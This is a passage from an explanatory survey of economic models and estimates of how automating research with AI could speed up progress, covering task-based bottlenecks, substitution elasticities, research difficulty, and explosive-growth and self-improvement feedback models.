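| Unlimited | 2.25 | 9 | 225 | No ceiling |

Automating 90% of human tasks therefore falls further short of full automation as the machines get better. With a tenfold improvement, it delivers over 60% of the speed of full automation, but with a hundredfold improvement it delivers about a quarter.

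These multiples apply to the initial rate of progress. If research gets harder as a field advances (β above zero), the growth rate then falls. With β at 1, for example, a tenfold increase in the growth rate would disappear once the technology had become ten times better.

### What a tenfold acceleration would take

Jones defines "transformative AI" as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth to about 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. Setting the speedup in the formula to 10 gives the machine productivity required at each level of automation.

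| Human tasks that machines take over | Rise in machine productivity needed |
|---|---|
| Half | Impossible |
| 53% | Unlimited |
| 60% | 116 times |
| 80% | 11 times |
| 90% | 6.4 times |
| All | 4.4 times |

Just past the threshold, automating a few more tasks is worth more than a very large gain in intelligence. The threshold is about 30% of human tasks if σ is 2/3 and 68% if σ is 1/3, so a forecast made without a measured value of σ is not very useful.

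The table describes a single jump in automation, but automation may continue. At σ = 1/2, each halving of the remaining human tasks quadruples the ceiling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues on similar grounds that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent AI progress from accelerating if automation advances quickly enough.

### AI is only part of the machinery

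In these tables, every machine improves at once, including the furnaces. Jones also considers a case where AI does only half of the machine tasks and other equipment does the rest. Even if AI becomes infinitely productive at its half, the average productivity of all machines rises only fourfold, because the average gives most weight to the least productive tasks. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of (1 − 1/2 × 1/3)⁻² = 1.44, instead of 2.25.

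The starting value of s is based on labour's share of research spending, which is about two-thirds in the United States and other rich countries. Recent American data support this figure. In 2023, companies spent $681 billion on domestic research that they paid for themselves, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. Salaries and benefits made up 50% of this, stock-based pay 12% and temporary staff 4%.

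But machinery is only part of the other third. Equipment, leased facilities and depreciation account for about 7% of the total. The rest of that third goes on materials, outside contracts (which pay for other companies' staff and machines) and miscellaneous costs. If s were 7%, unlimited productivity in existing machine tasks would speed up research by only about 15%.

The non-labour third also limits how much full automation can speed up progress. Suppose AI and robots did all of people's research work at no cost, while instruments and materials cost as much as before and worked no better. The bracket would fall to 1/3, and progress would be nine times as fast. In Jones's formula, progress has no ceiling at ρ = 0 only because m also raises the productivity of the instruments.

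This limit would vary by field. The center's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost* covers companies with fewer than ten employees, where wages and benefits were 76% of research costs in computer systems design but 39% in scientific research services. By the same calculation, free labour would speed up research by a factor of 18 in the first industry and 2.7 in the second. Companies this small may not be typical, and some of their other costs are payments for outside research, so the gap between the two industries is more informative than either number.

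*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI companies. A measured speedup on human tasks tends to overstate the gain in research output, because people's work is only a fraction of what research requires.

### A second bottleneck between fields

The multiple so far describes one field, but economic growth depends on many. Jones sees a "double bottleneck" here. Fast progress in software does not make up for slow progress in housing or health care, so the slow fields hold back the average a second time.

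Suppose productivity normally grows by 2% a year throughout the economy, and AI raises this to 20% in one half. If σ between the two halves is 1/2 and workers can move freely, overall productivity growth jumps to about 10% in the first year. But the fast half's products become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them, and growth falls to about 7% after ten years and 3% after 30. To raise overall growth tenfold and keep it there, AI would have to speed up research in nearly every large part of the economy.

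Jones points out that a much smaller acceleration would still have large effects. In the 1.44-fold case, productivity growth would rise from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, and living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times.

### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Jones presents the model partly as a way to measure the "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase he takes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The AI has no body but can direct people and control laboratory equipment.

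Amodei thinks five things could limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, human and legal constraints, and the laws of physics. He still expects such an AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration.

He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck or lengthy experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a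 gene-editing tool. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that an important idea can go unnoticed for a long time. Amodei also cites mRNA vaccines, but that example supports his argument less because he attributes the delay to a lack of support from other scientists, and a million more brilliant researchers might have had the same trouble getting funds.

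Jones replies that if σ is 1/2 and a computer can do no more than half of today's human research tasks, even Amodei's AI would not bring a tenfold acceleration. The National Center's staff figures allow a rough guess at the share of tasks a computer could do. In 2023, 32% of the R&D employees of companies in the United States were technicians or support staff, and the rest were researchers. If AI took over all the researchers' tasks and none of the others, and headcount were a fair measure of tasks, a tenfold acceleration would be possible with machines 31 times as productive. This assumption is generous to AI, since many researchers also work with their hands. If the instruments did not improve, the maximum acceleration would be only 3.3-fold.

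The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI can improve the experiments themselves. Amodei expects it to, which is why his list of great discoveries consists mostly of new tools. He notes that the cost of reading and writing DNA has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, draws the opposite lesson from past tools. Microscopes and telescopes improved human sight almost without limit, and statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet he sees no sign that economics has advanced ten times as fast since, though he admits that this is hard to measure.

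Jones and Amodei also expect different patterns over time. In Jones's model, the acceleration is greatest at the start and then fades if research gets harder. Amodei expects bottlenecks to be tightest at the start and AI to gradually find ways around them, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments.

### Testing the assumptions

Jones's large multiples depend on money and people moving to wherever they are needed. He holds wages and machine prices constant, which is reasonable for one laboratory and perhaps for all research, since R&D is only about 3% of the economy. But if AI transformed many fields at once, they would all compete for the people who can do the remaining tasks. Those people's wages would rise because, as Jones said in his 2026 talk, pay goes to whatever is hard to do. A fixed budget would then buy fewer extra people than the formula implies.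 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar model of AI research but fixes the number of researchers and the amount of computing hardware instead of prices.

The model also assumes that people are equally good at every task, so a chemist whose design work is automated can start running clinical trials the next day. In reality, retraining takes years, and some people would never become good at running trials. The table below shows the ceilings for unlimited machine productivity under less convenient assumptions, with the other values unchanged.

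| Human tasks that stay human | Laboratory can hire more people at the same wage | Same number of people, free to change tasks | Same number of people, nobody changes tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| A tenth | 225 | 150 | 15 |

Being unable to hire reduces the gain by a third, while being unable to move people reduces it far more, cutting the largest multiple from 225 to 15. In the short run, the right-hand column is probably more accurate for fields that need specialised workers, though wages would give people a strong reason to retrain.

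The model uses a fixed list of tasks, but new tools change that list. Jones mentions an analysis by the economist Bronwyn Hall of particle physics, where computers hugely improved some key tasks and people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create work for people, as A-Lab did when chemists had to recheck its X-ray patterns, and each added human task lowers the multiple. AI can also shorten the list, as the battery-life predictions of Zhang and colleagues did, which is the sort of reorganisation Amodei has in mind. Jones's model cannot predict how often such reorganisation will happen, though it can describe the result afterwards.

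The model also does not cover which projects researchers choose. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also opens up opportunities for competitors to build on each discovery. In a simulation, this eventually pushes researchers back towards safer combinations of similar ideas, and knowledge grows more slowly beyond a certain level of automation. The simulation uses assumed values, so it shows only that this could happen.

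Finally, the model includes costs but not the time spent waiting for results. As with the six-day battery tests, a bigger budget allows more trials at once but does not shorten any of them. Where each trial depends on the one before, even the multiples in the right-hand column are therefore too high.

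## Statistical estimates of how far machines can replace researchers

Jones's model gives very different forecasts for different values of σ, so economists have tried to estimate σ from records of research. They have also tried to estimate β, the research difficulty exponent, which determines how quickly an acceleration fades.

### Two ways to measure σ

The first method uses prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, companies use more computing per researcher, and the size of the increase depends on how well computing can replace people. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible,

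ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is the amount of computing, H is the number of researchers, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of computing. Suppose the price of computing halves, wages stay the same, and the company used to spend a dollar on computing for every dollar of wages.

| σ | Computing per researcher | Spending on computing per dollar of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | $0.50 |
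| 1/2 | 1.4 times as much | $0.71 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | $1.00 |
| 2 | 4 times as much | $2.00 |

When an input gets cheaper, σ is above 1 if companies spend a larger share of their budget on it and below 1 if they spend a smaller share.

The second method compares the results of projects that combined people and computing in different proportions. When σ is 1, doubling the computing raises output by the same percentage however few people there are. When σ is below 1, lopsided projects do worse than they would if σ were 1. Economists can therefore add a term to their regression for how lopsided each project is, and the term's sign shows whether σ is above or below 1.

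### Computer vision, 2012 to 2021

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, applied the second method to computer vision. They collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 and used 136 in their main regression. Each model was evaluated on one of two standard tests, classifying photographs or finding objects in them.

They measured progress by comparing each model with earlier ones, counting both the rise in accuracy and the fall in errors. A model that raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, would score ln(84/80) + ln(20/16) = 0.27, mostly because it removed a fifth of the errors. They estimated how much computing each model used from the training details in its paper.

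The skill of the research team was harder to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' track records. They made the network compress its information about the authors into a single number, which they used as the measure of skill. This number predicts citations far better than counts of earlier papers do. But it has no natural unit, so it is unclear what twice as much skill means, and any estimate of how skill trades off against computing is also vague.

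In the main regression, 1% more computing sped up progress by about 0.15% to 0.18%, and 1% more skill sped it up by 0.28% to 0.30%. The estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1. Across all versions of the regression, a laboratory with an optimal budget would spend 29% to 44% of it on computing. In American universities, equipment is typically only 3% to 20% of research spending in science and engineering.

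This difference matters for growth because an economy can keep building computers, while the number of researchers grows only with the population. In the model that Besiroglu and colleagues use, long-run productivity growth is

g = n · (k + h) / (β − k)

where n is the growth rate of the workforce, and k and h are the percentage gains in the pace of research from 1% more equipment and 1% more labour. They set β at 1/2 and h at 0.4, based on earlier studies, and chose k to match the spending shares from their main regression. If all research became like computer vision, productivity would then grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% in the United States from 1948 to 2021. These are the figures in the 2022 preprint. The journal *Research Policy* published the study in 2024, according to Research Professional News' *AI can produce huge benefits in R&D efficiency, finds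 study* (2024).

The forecast is less secure than the regression. It uses only the ratio of k to h from the computer-vision data, and the value of h in those data was below 0.4. If all research took on both estimated values, the same formula would give growth of 1.2% to 1.5% a year, which is little or no faster than the historical average. (This assumes that the workforce grows by 1% a year, the rate that reproduces the published forecasts.)

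Computer vision is also a field where extra computing is unusually likely to help, because it had millions of labelled photographs, a clear way to score results and no physical experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues note that extra computing may help less where data are scarce, as with protein structures, which are each expensive to measure. They expect people to produce the missing data wherever the research is valuable enough. But in much of science, producing the data is the slow physical step, as it was for Google's aptamers.

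They argue that the findings should carry over because the same kinds of neural network work in many fields, and because performance improves with computing in a similar way for images, language and mathematics. This is a good reason to expect similar results in the rest of machine learning, but a weaker one for chemistry or medicine. Papers that report their computing may also come from teams that use it especially well, which would make computing look more productive than it is. But the data cover only each model's final training run, and the resulting errors would tend to make computing look less productive.

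### AI companies, 2014 to 2024

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied the price method to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They combined staff numbers, wages, rental prices for AI chips and estimates of training compute into 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The first regression gives a σ of 2.58, which would make computing and researchers strong substitutes. The second gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. With the larger of the two standard errors reported for each estimate, the first σ could plausibly lie between 1.3 and 3.9, and the second could be at most about 0.7. The gap between them is therefore too wide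 to be due to chance alone.

The first regression counts calculations as the input that researchers need, while the second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, because a trick that improves a small model may fail on a large one. The same history can support both results, as the following example with simplified, invented numbers shows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
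| Price of a calculation, relative to wages | 1 | 1/4 |
| Calculations per researcher | 1 | 36 |
| Calculations needed for one full-size experiment | 1 | 36 |
| Price of a full-size experiment, relative to wages | 1 | 9 |
| Full-size experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

Calculations became four times cheaper relative to wages, and the company used 36 times as many per researcher, so σ is ln 36 / ln 4, or about 2.6. But each experiment also came to need 36 times as many calculations, which made it nine times as expensive relative to wages. The company still ran as many experiments per researcher as before, so σ is zero if we count experiments instead of calculations.

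Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The first regression has better data, but adding the size of the largest models changed σ completely, which should not have happened if calculations alone mattered. This change seems to reflect a real need for large experiments. However, the second regression has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

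Even the ratio for that one year is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The two sources may define training differently. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect σ, but there is little reason to assume the ratio held steady for a decade.

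Newer work has not settled the question. Whitfill and Wu, with seven co-authors, call their own findings inconclusive in the same September 2026 paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, assumes that σ between research tasks is below 1 but does not estimate it.

The uncertainty about σ matters even if we know it is below 1. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a σ of 0.83 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers, using only today's computing, would improve AI software about 30 times as fast as now. If σ were 1/2 and researchers and computing were equally important, they would improve it at most twice as fast as now.

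### Teams of people

The σ of 1/2 in Jones's main example matches his earlier finding from a study of human teams. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) examined 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. They estimated a citation score for each person from work done alone and with different partners, then looked at how team members' scores combine to predict citations to their joint work.

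Suppose one author scores 10 and the other scores 2. If the two could fully replace each other, their joint paper would score 6, the ordinary average. It would score 4.5 if σ were 1, and 3.3, the harmonic mean, if σ were 1/2. Results in the median field were close to the harmonic mean, so the weaker author influenced the joint score more than the stronger one did.

This is good evidence that a brilliant colleague often cannot make up for a weak one. It is weaker evidence about AI, because it measures how well people with different abilities replace each other within a team, and people have limited time and specialise. A biologist who designs excellent experiments may have no time to redo a partner's careless statistics, but an AI system that was good enough at both jobs could do both.

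A low σ can also make AI more valuable, depending on which job it takes over. If AI replaced the partner who scores 2 and itself scored 10, the team's score would triple from 3.3 to 10. If it instead replaced the partner who scores 10, the team's score would rise only to 4, even if AI were infinitely good at the job. To forecast the effect of AI, we therefore need to know both σ and which tasks AI can do.

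### How fast research gets harder

Extra research effort adds less to growth if each discovery makes the next one harder. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones (a different economist from the Jones of the task model) and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it, and measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers.

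In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 14 years. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.

We calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, this is 6.8% a year divided by 35% a year, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, β is 3.1. Research productivity fell at a similar rate in both, but chips improved about 20 times as fast, so chip research became only slightly harder with each doubling of the technology.

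*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates β for AI software using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, for combined growth of about 3.2-fold when weighted by their estimated shares of spending. Over the same period, the computing needed to train a model of given ability fell by about two-thirds a year, a threefold improvement. Inputs and output grew at nearly the same rate, so β is about 1.

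| What improves | β | Research effort needed to keep up the pace once the technology has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much |
| Number of transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| AI software | About 1 | About twice as much |

These values depend on the unit of measurement. If we measured chips by the square root of the number of transistors, β would double to 0.4, even though the history of chips would be the same. The table therefore does not show that AI research is intrinsically five times as hard as chip research.

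The figures also assume that doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a more general equation that allows for researchers getting in each other's way:

growth rate of technology = constant · (technology)⁻ᵝ · (research effort)^λ

If doubling research effort raises the pace of progress by only 41%, λ is 1/2. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β, so if λ is 1/2, the β values in the table would all be half as large. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which suggests that λ is below 1.

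For AI that improves itself, the most important quantity is the ratio λ/β. In the simplest models, progress in AI software can keep accelerating without more computing power if this ratio is above 1. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though the ranges were very wide. The estimate based on the OpenAI figures is just below 1.

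All these estimates fall well below 1 if computing is a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. If σ between computing and labour is 1, and AI adds researchers but no computing, only the remaining third of the input grows, so the effective ratio is a third as large, about 0.3 for OpenAI.

Data on AI progress are poor too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of yearly improvement in AI software that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold. The estimates differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training. If inputs tripled each year, β would be 2.7 with the lowest estimate and 0.5 with the highest.

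Research effort is often hard to match to the right invention. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they did not know which research to count. Language models use a technique inspired by computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses part of the effort. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The records are too noisy to reveal the effect of research, so this result does not mean that research is useless.

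Output can be just as uncertain. One estimate cited by Erdil and colleagues is that China's productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004. Another data set puts the growth near zero because it uses a higher estimate of China's output in 1978.

### Data from before AI could do research

All the estimates of σ come from years when machines could do little of the thinking in research. The computers in the vision study trained networks that people had designed, and Ahmadpoor and Jones studied only people. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, though they consider 2024 a borderline case. Their σ therefore measures how well people and the computers they run experiments on can replace each other, not how well an AI researcher can replace a human one.

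The σ estimated from company spending also differs from the one in Jones's model, which measures substitution between tasks. Suppose that designing and testing a material are poor substitutes, with a σ of 1/2, but that cheaper machines gradually take over parts of both. A company would then spend more on machines and less on people, and an economist using the price method could find a σ above 1 between machines and people, so a high estimate from company spending does not rule out bottlenecks.

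The estimates of β have a similar problem. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automated research could increase it by orders of magnitude within a few years. Because the equation has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, it would predict almost instant progress with enough AI researchers, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

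Experiments could provide better evidence than more years of the same records. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much they improve the software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes randomly varying both labour and computing. As a cheaper alternative, it suggests asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

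Doubling one input would be a weak test, however. As with the companies that adopted coding agents, different values of σ are hard to tell apart until one input has grown many times over. No company could hire ten times as many researchers for a month, but it could run ten times as many copies of an AI system, and the same paper suggests using AI labour in place of human labour. The companies have already begun to vary this input on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

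## Growth models in which automated research makes growth explode

In the growth models that allow an explosion, ideas raise output, output is invested in machines, and machines produce more ideas. The research difficulty exponent, β, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determine whether this loop gets stronger or weaker with each cycle.

### Automating goods and automating research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) sets out the basic conditions for explosive growth. Benjamin Jones is the Jones of the task model, and Charles Jones co-wrote the study of whether ideas are getting harder to find.

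They begin with the production of goods, where technology improves at a steady rate and machines do a fixed share of the tasks. If σ is 1, long-run growth in income per person is

growth of technology / (1 − machines' share of tasks)

With technology improving by 1% a year, income grows by 1.5% a year if machines do a third of the tasks, 2% if they do half, and 10% if they do nine-tenths. More automation raises growth because machines help to produce more machines. By this formula, two centuries of automation should have raised growth repeatedly, but American growth was fairly steady for most of the twentieth century.

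Aghion and colleagues therefore prefer a σ below 1. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at about 2% a year, and machines' share of income never rises much above a third, even as their share of tasks approaches 100%. This is because the things machines make become so cheap that people spend most of their money on what humans still make.

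If machines do every task, however, output equals technology times capital, and each improvement in technology permanently raises the rate at which the stock of machines can grow. The growth rate keeps rising but is finite at any given date.

If machines do all the research but people still make the goods, growth can become infinite in finite time only if β is below 1, assuming that doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3.1. Trammell and Korinek calculate in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that, with roughly this value, automating research alone would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

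Automating research could still give growth a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. Some of the extra research could also go into automating the production of goods, which would make the acceleration permanent.

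| What machines do | σ | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every goods task, with steadily improving technology | Any | Rises without limit, but is finite at every date |
| Every research task, while people make the goods | Any | Diverges in finite time if β is below 1 |
| A fixed share of the tasks in both | 1 | Diverges if machines' share of research tasks is more than β times people's share of goods tasks |
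| A fixed share of the tasks in both | Below 1 | Returns to a rate set by the growth of the workforce |
| Every task in both | Any | Diverges whatever the value of β |

Under the rule in the third row, with β at 3.1 and equal automation in goods and research, machines would have to do 76% of all tasks for growth to explode. If their share of income is a fair guide, they already do about a third, so they would have to take over nearly two-thirds of the tasks people do now.

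Aghion and colleagues also raise an objection about incentives. A company profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it. In one version of their model, machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. If the machines are very fast, each invention is profitable so briefly that the human step is no longer worth paying for, and growth fades. This matters less if machines can do both steps cheaply, or if governments pay for the research.

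### How long an explosion can take

The last row of the table sounds dramatic, but a simple illustration shows that it could be a slow process. Suppose machines do all work, output is technology (A) times capital (K), and fixed shares of output go into new machines and into research. If machines do not wear out, then

growth of capital: g = s · A

growth of technology: Ȧ/A = c · A⁻ᵝ · (A · K)

where s is the share of output invested in machines and c is a constant. Since s is fixed, g rises at the same rate as technology. The growth of technology settles at g/β. If it were any faster, research would get harder too quickly for the budget to keep up, and if it were any slower, the growing budget would speed it up. Capital growth therefore rises by g²/β a year, which gives

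g(t) = g₀ / (1 − g₀t/β)

This becomes infinite after β/g₀ years. With β at 3.1, that is 62 years if capital starts growing at 5% a year and about 16 years if it starts at 20%.

| Years from the start | Growth of capital | Output, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 31 | 10% | 17 times |
| 46.5 | 20% | 290 times |
| 54.3 | 40% | 5,000 times |
| 58.1 | 80% | 86,000 times |
| 62 | Infinite | Infinite |

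Each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before. For the first three decades, an economist would see a very strong boom and might not be able to tell that growth would later explode.

The starting growth rate depends on how quickly machines can produce output equal to their own value. If they take one year and the economy invests a fifth of that output, capital grows at 20% a year. If they take four years, it grows at 5%.

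The result also depends heavily on β, and 3.1 may be too high for machines. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that allows for a decline in the average ability of researchers as their numbers grew. Copies of the best AI system would not decline in ability this way. That estimate corresponds to a β of about 1.7, which would shorten the 62 years to 33. Aghion and colleagues add that AI might absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can, though it would have to search the same pool of ideas, and the easy ones may be gone. If researchers also get in each other's way, so that doubling their effort raises the pace by only 41%, the same historical record implies 82 years.

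### A network of research sectors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, replace the single research sector with a network. Some researchers improve AI software, others improve computing hardware, and others improve technology in the rest of the economy. Progress in one sector can speed up research in the others, since better chips can run more AI workers and better software gets more work out of each chip. The model also includes economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

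In their model, this depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each sector, and the share of human tasks that AI takes over. In a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues report that AI taking over 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that 8% would double the long-run growth rate.

The small gap between doubling and exploding is typical of feedback. Suppose an extra dollar of output leads, through all the feedback loops combined, to another k dollars, which lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) dollars, which is $2 when k is 0.5, $5 when k is 0.8 and $10 when k is 0.9. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit.

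The 13% threshold is far below the two-thirds in the one-sector calculation, mainly because chip research has a low β. Automating a task in hardware research therefore contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. The threshold would be higher if chips are about to become harder to improve as transistors approach physical limits on their size.

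In the paper's fastest illustration, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. But an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach that point, as in the 62-year example.

All these figures assume that σ is 1, so the remaining 87% of human tasks never become a bottleneck. The figures depend mostly on this assumption. In Benjamin Jones's task model with σ at 1/2, if machines replaced people in 13% of human research tasks, research would become only about three times as fast, even if every machine became infinitely productive. Davidson and colleagues themselves think bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI, and Jones and Tonetti find that bottlenecks make the acceleration remarkably slow.

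Davidson and his co-authors reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The earlier model by Aghion and colleagues helps to explain why, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At σ = 1/2, as in Jones's task model, halving the number of tasks left to researchers allows a fourfold gain in effective research. If machines halved that number every ten years and were plentiful enough on the automated tasks, effective research would grow by about 15% a year with no increase in the number of researchers.

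However, a steady rate of automation produces only steady growth. For growth to explode, each halving has to come sooner than the last, or machines have to take over every task. The number of machines must also grow faster than the effective research effort, or machines become the scarce input. The reply is mathematically sound, but it depends on how fast the share of tasks that AI can do will rise when only the most difficult tasks are left, which is harder to know than the share itself.

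### AI software that improves itself

Automated research could first form a feedback loop in software, because software research needs no factory and AI already does part of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes how AI systems add to the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and how this workforce then produces better AI systems.

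*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition for the loop to keep accelerating without any more people or computing power. It is the product of three numbers:

(gain in software efficiency from more research) × (gain in research from more capable AI) × (gain in AI capability from more efficient software) > 1

Each gain is the percentage rise in one quantity when the other rises by 1%, and the first accounts for research getting harder. The paper measures capability with an index compiled by Epoch AI. On this scale, the loop sustains itself if each one-point rise makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reported speedups gives about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

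So the loop is at about 60% of the strength it needs. By the same arithmetic as with the extra dollar, feedback of that strength would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, but progress would then stop accelerating. The 9% may be too high, since engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the paper finds that the figure has been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold soon.

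A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. If the program code that runs a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency, and any further gains must come from elsewhere. The paper predicts that such imbalances will cause growth spurts that fade. AI could also get better at the narrow skill of optimising AI systems without getting much better at the broad range of work that makes up the economy. Software would then improve rapidly without explosive economic growth.

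Much of this literature treats better software simply as a way to run more copies of an AI researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore separates efficiency, which increases the amount of AI labour on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which lets AI do new tasks. The same race between adding workers and shortening the list of human tasks occurs in the economy as a whole.

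*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement somewhat like an epidemic, using a single number that measures the strength of the feedback relative to how fast research gets harder. The effect of an improvement grows with each development cycle if this number is above 1 and weakens if it is below 1. If companies learn from one another, the industry as a whole can be above 1 even though no company would be on its own, which a regulator who looked at each company separately could miss.

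The length of each cycle also limits growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that AI capability cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If building and testing a new AI system always takes three months, only four systems can follow one another in a year, however much better each is than the last. If the generations instead took 12 months, then six, then three and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. Growth could still be faster than any exponential with a fixed generation time.

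Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a truly infinite result. A model can describe a long period of acceleration well and then fail when growth reaches some limit, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

If the software loop fades, two slower loops through hardware remain. AI can design better chips, and it can help to build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of being able to sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements by a research group that includes Davidson, supported only by qualitative arguments. The order is plausible, though, because building a second chip factory requires fewer new ideas than finding another improvement in software, even though it takes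 much longer.

### A century of progress in a decade

Growth could accelerate greatly without becoming infinite, or even continuing to rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could compress a century or more of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that AI's total research effort is growing more than 25-fold a year because of more chips and more efficient software, while human research effort grows by a few per cent. If this continued for even a few years after AI's contribution matched human researchers' contribution, total research effort would rise enormously.

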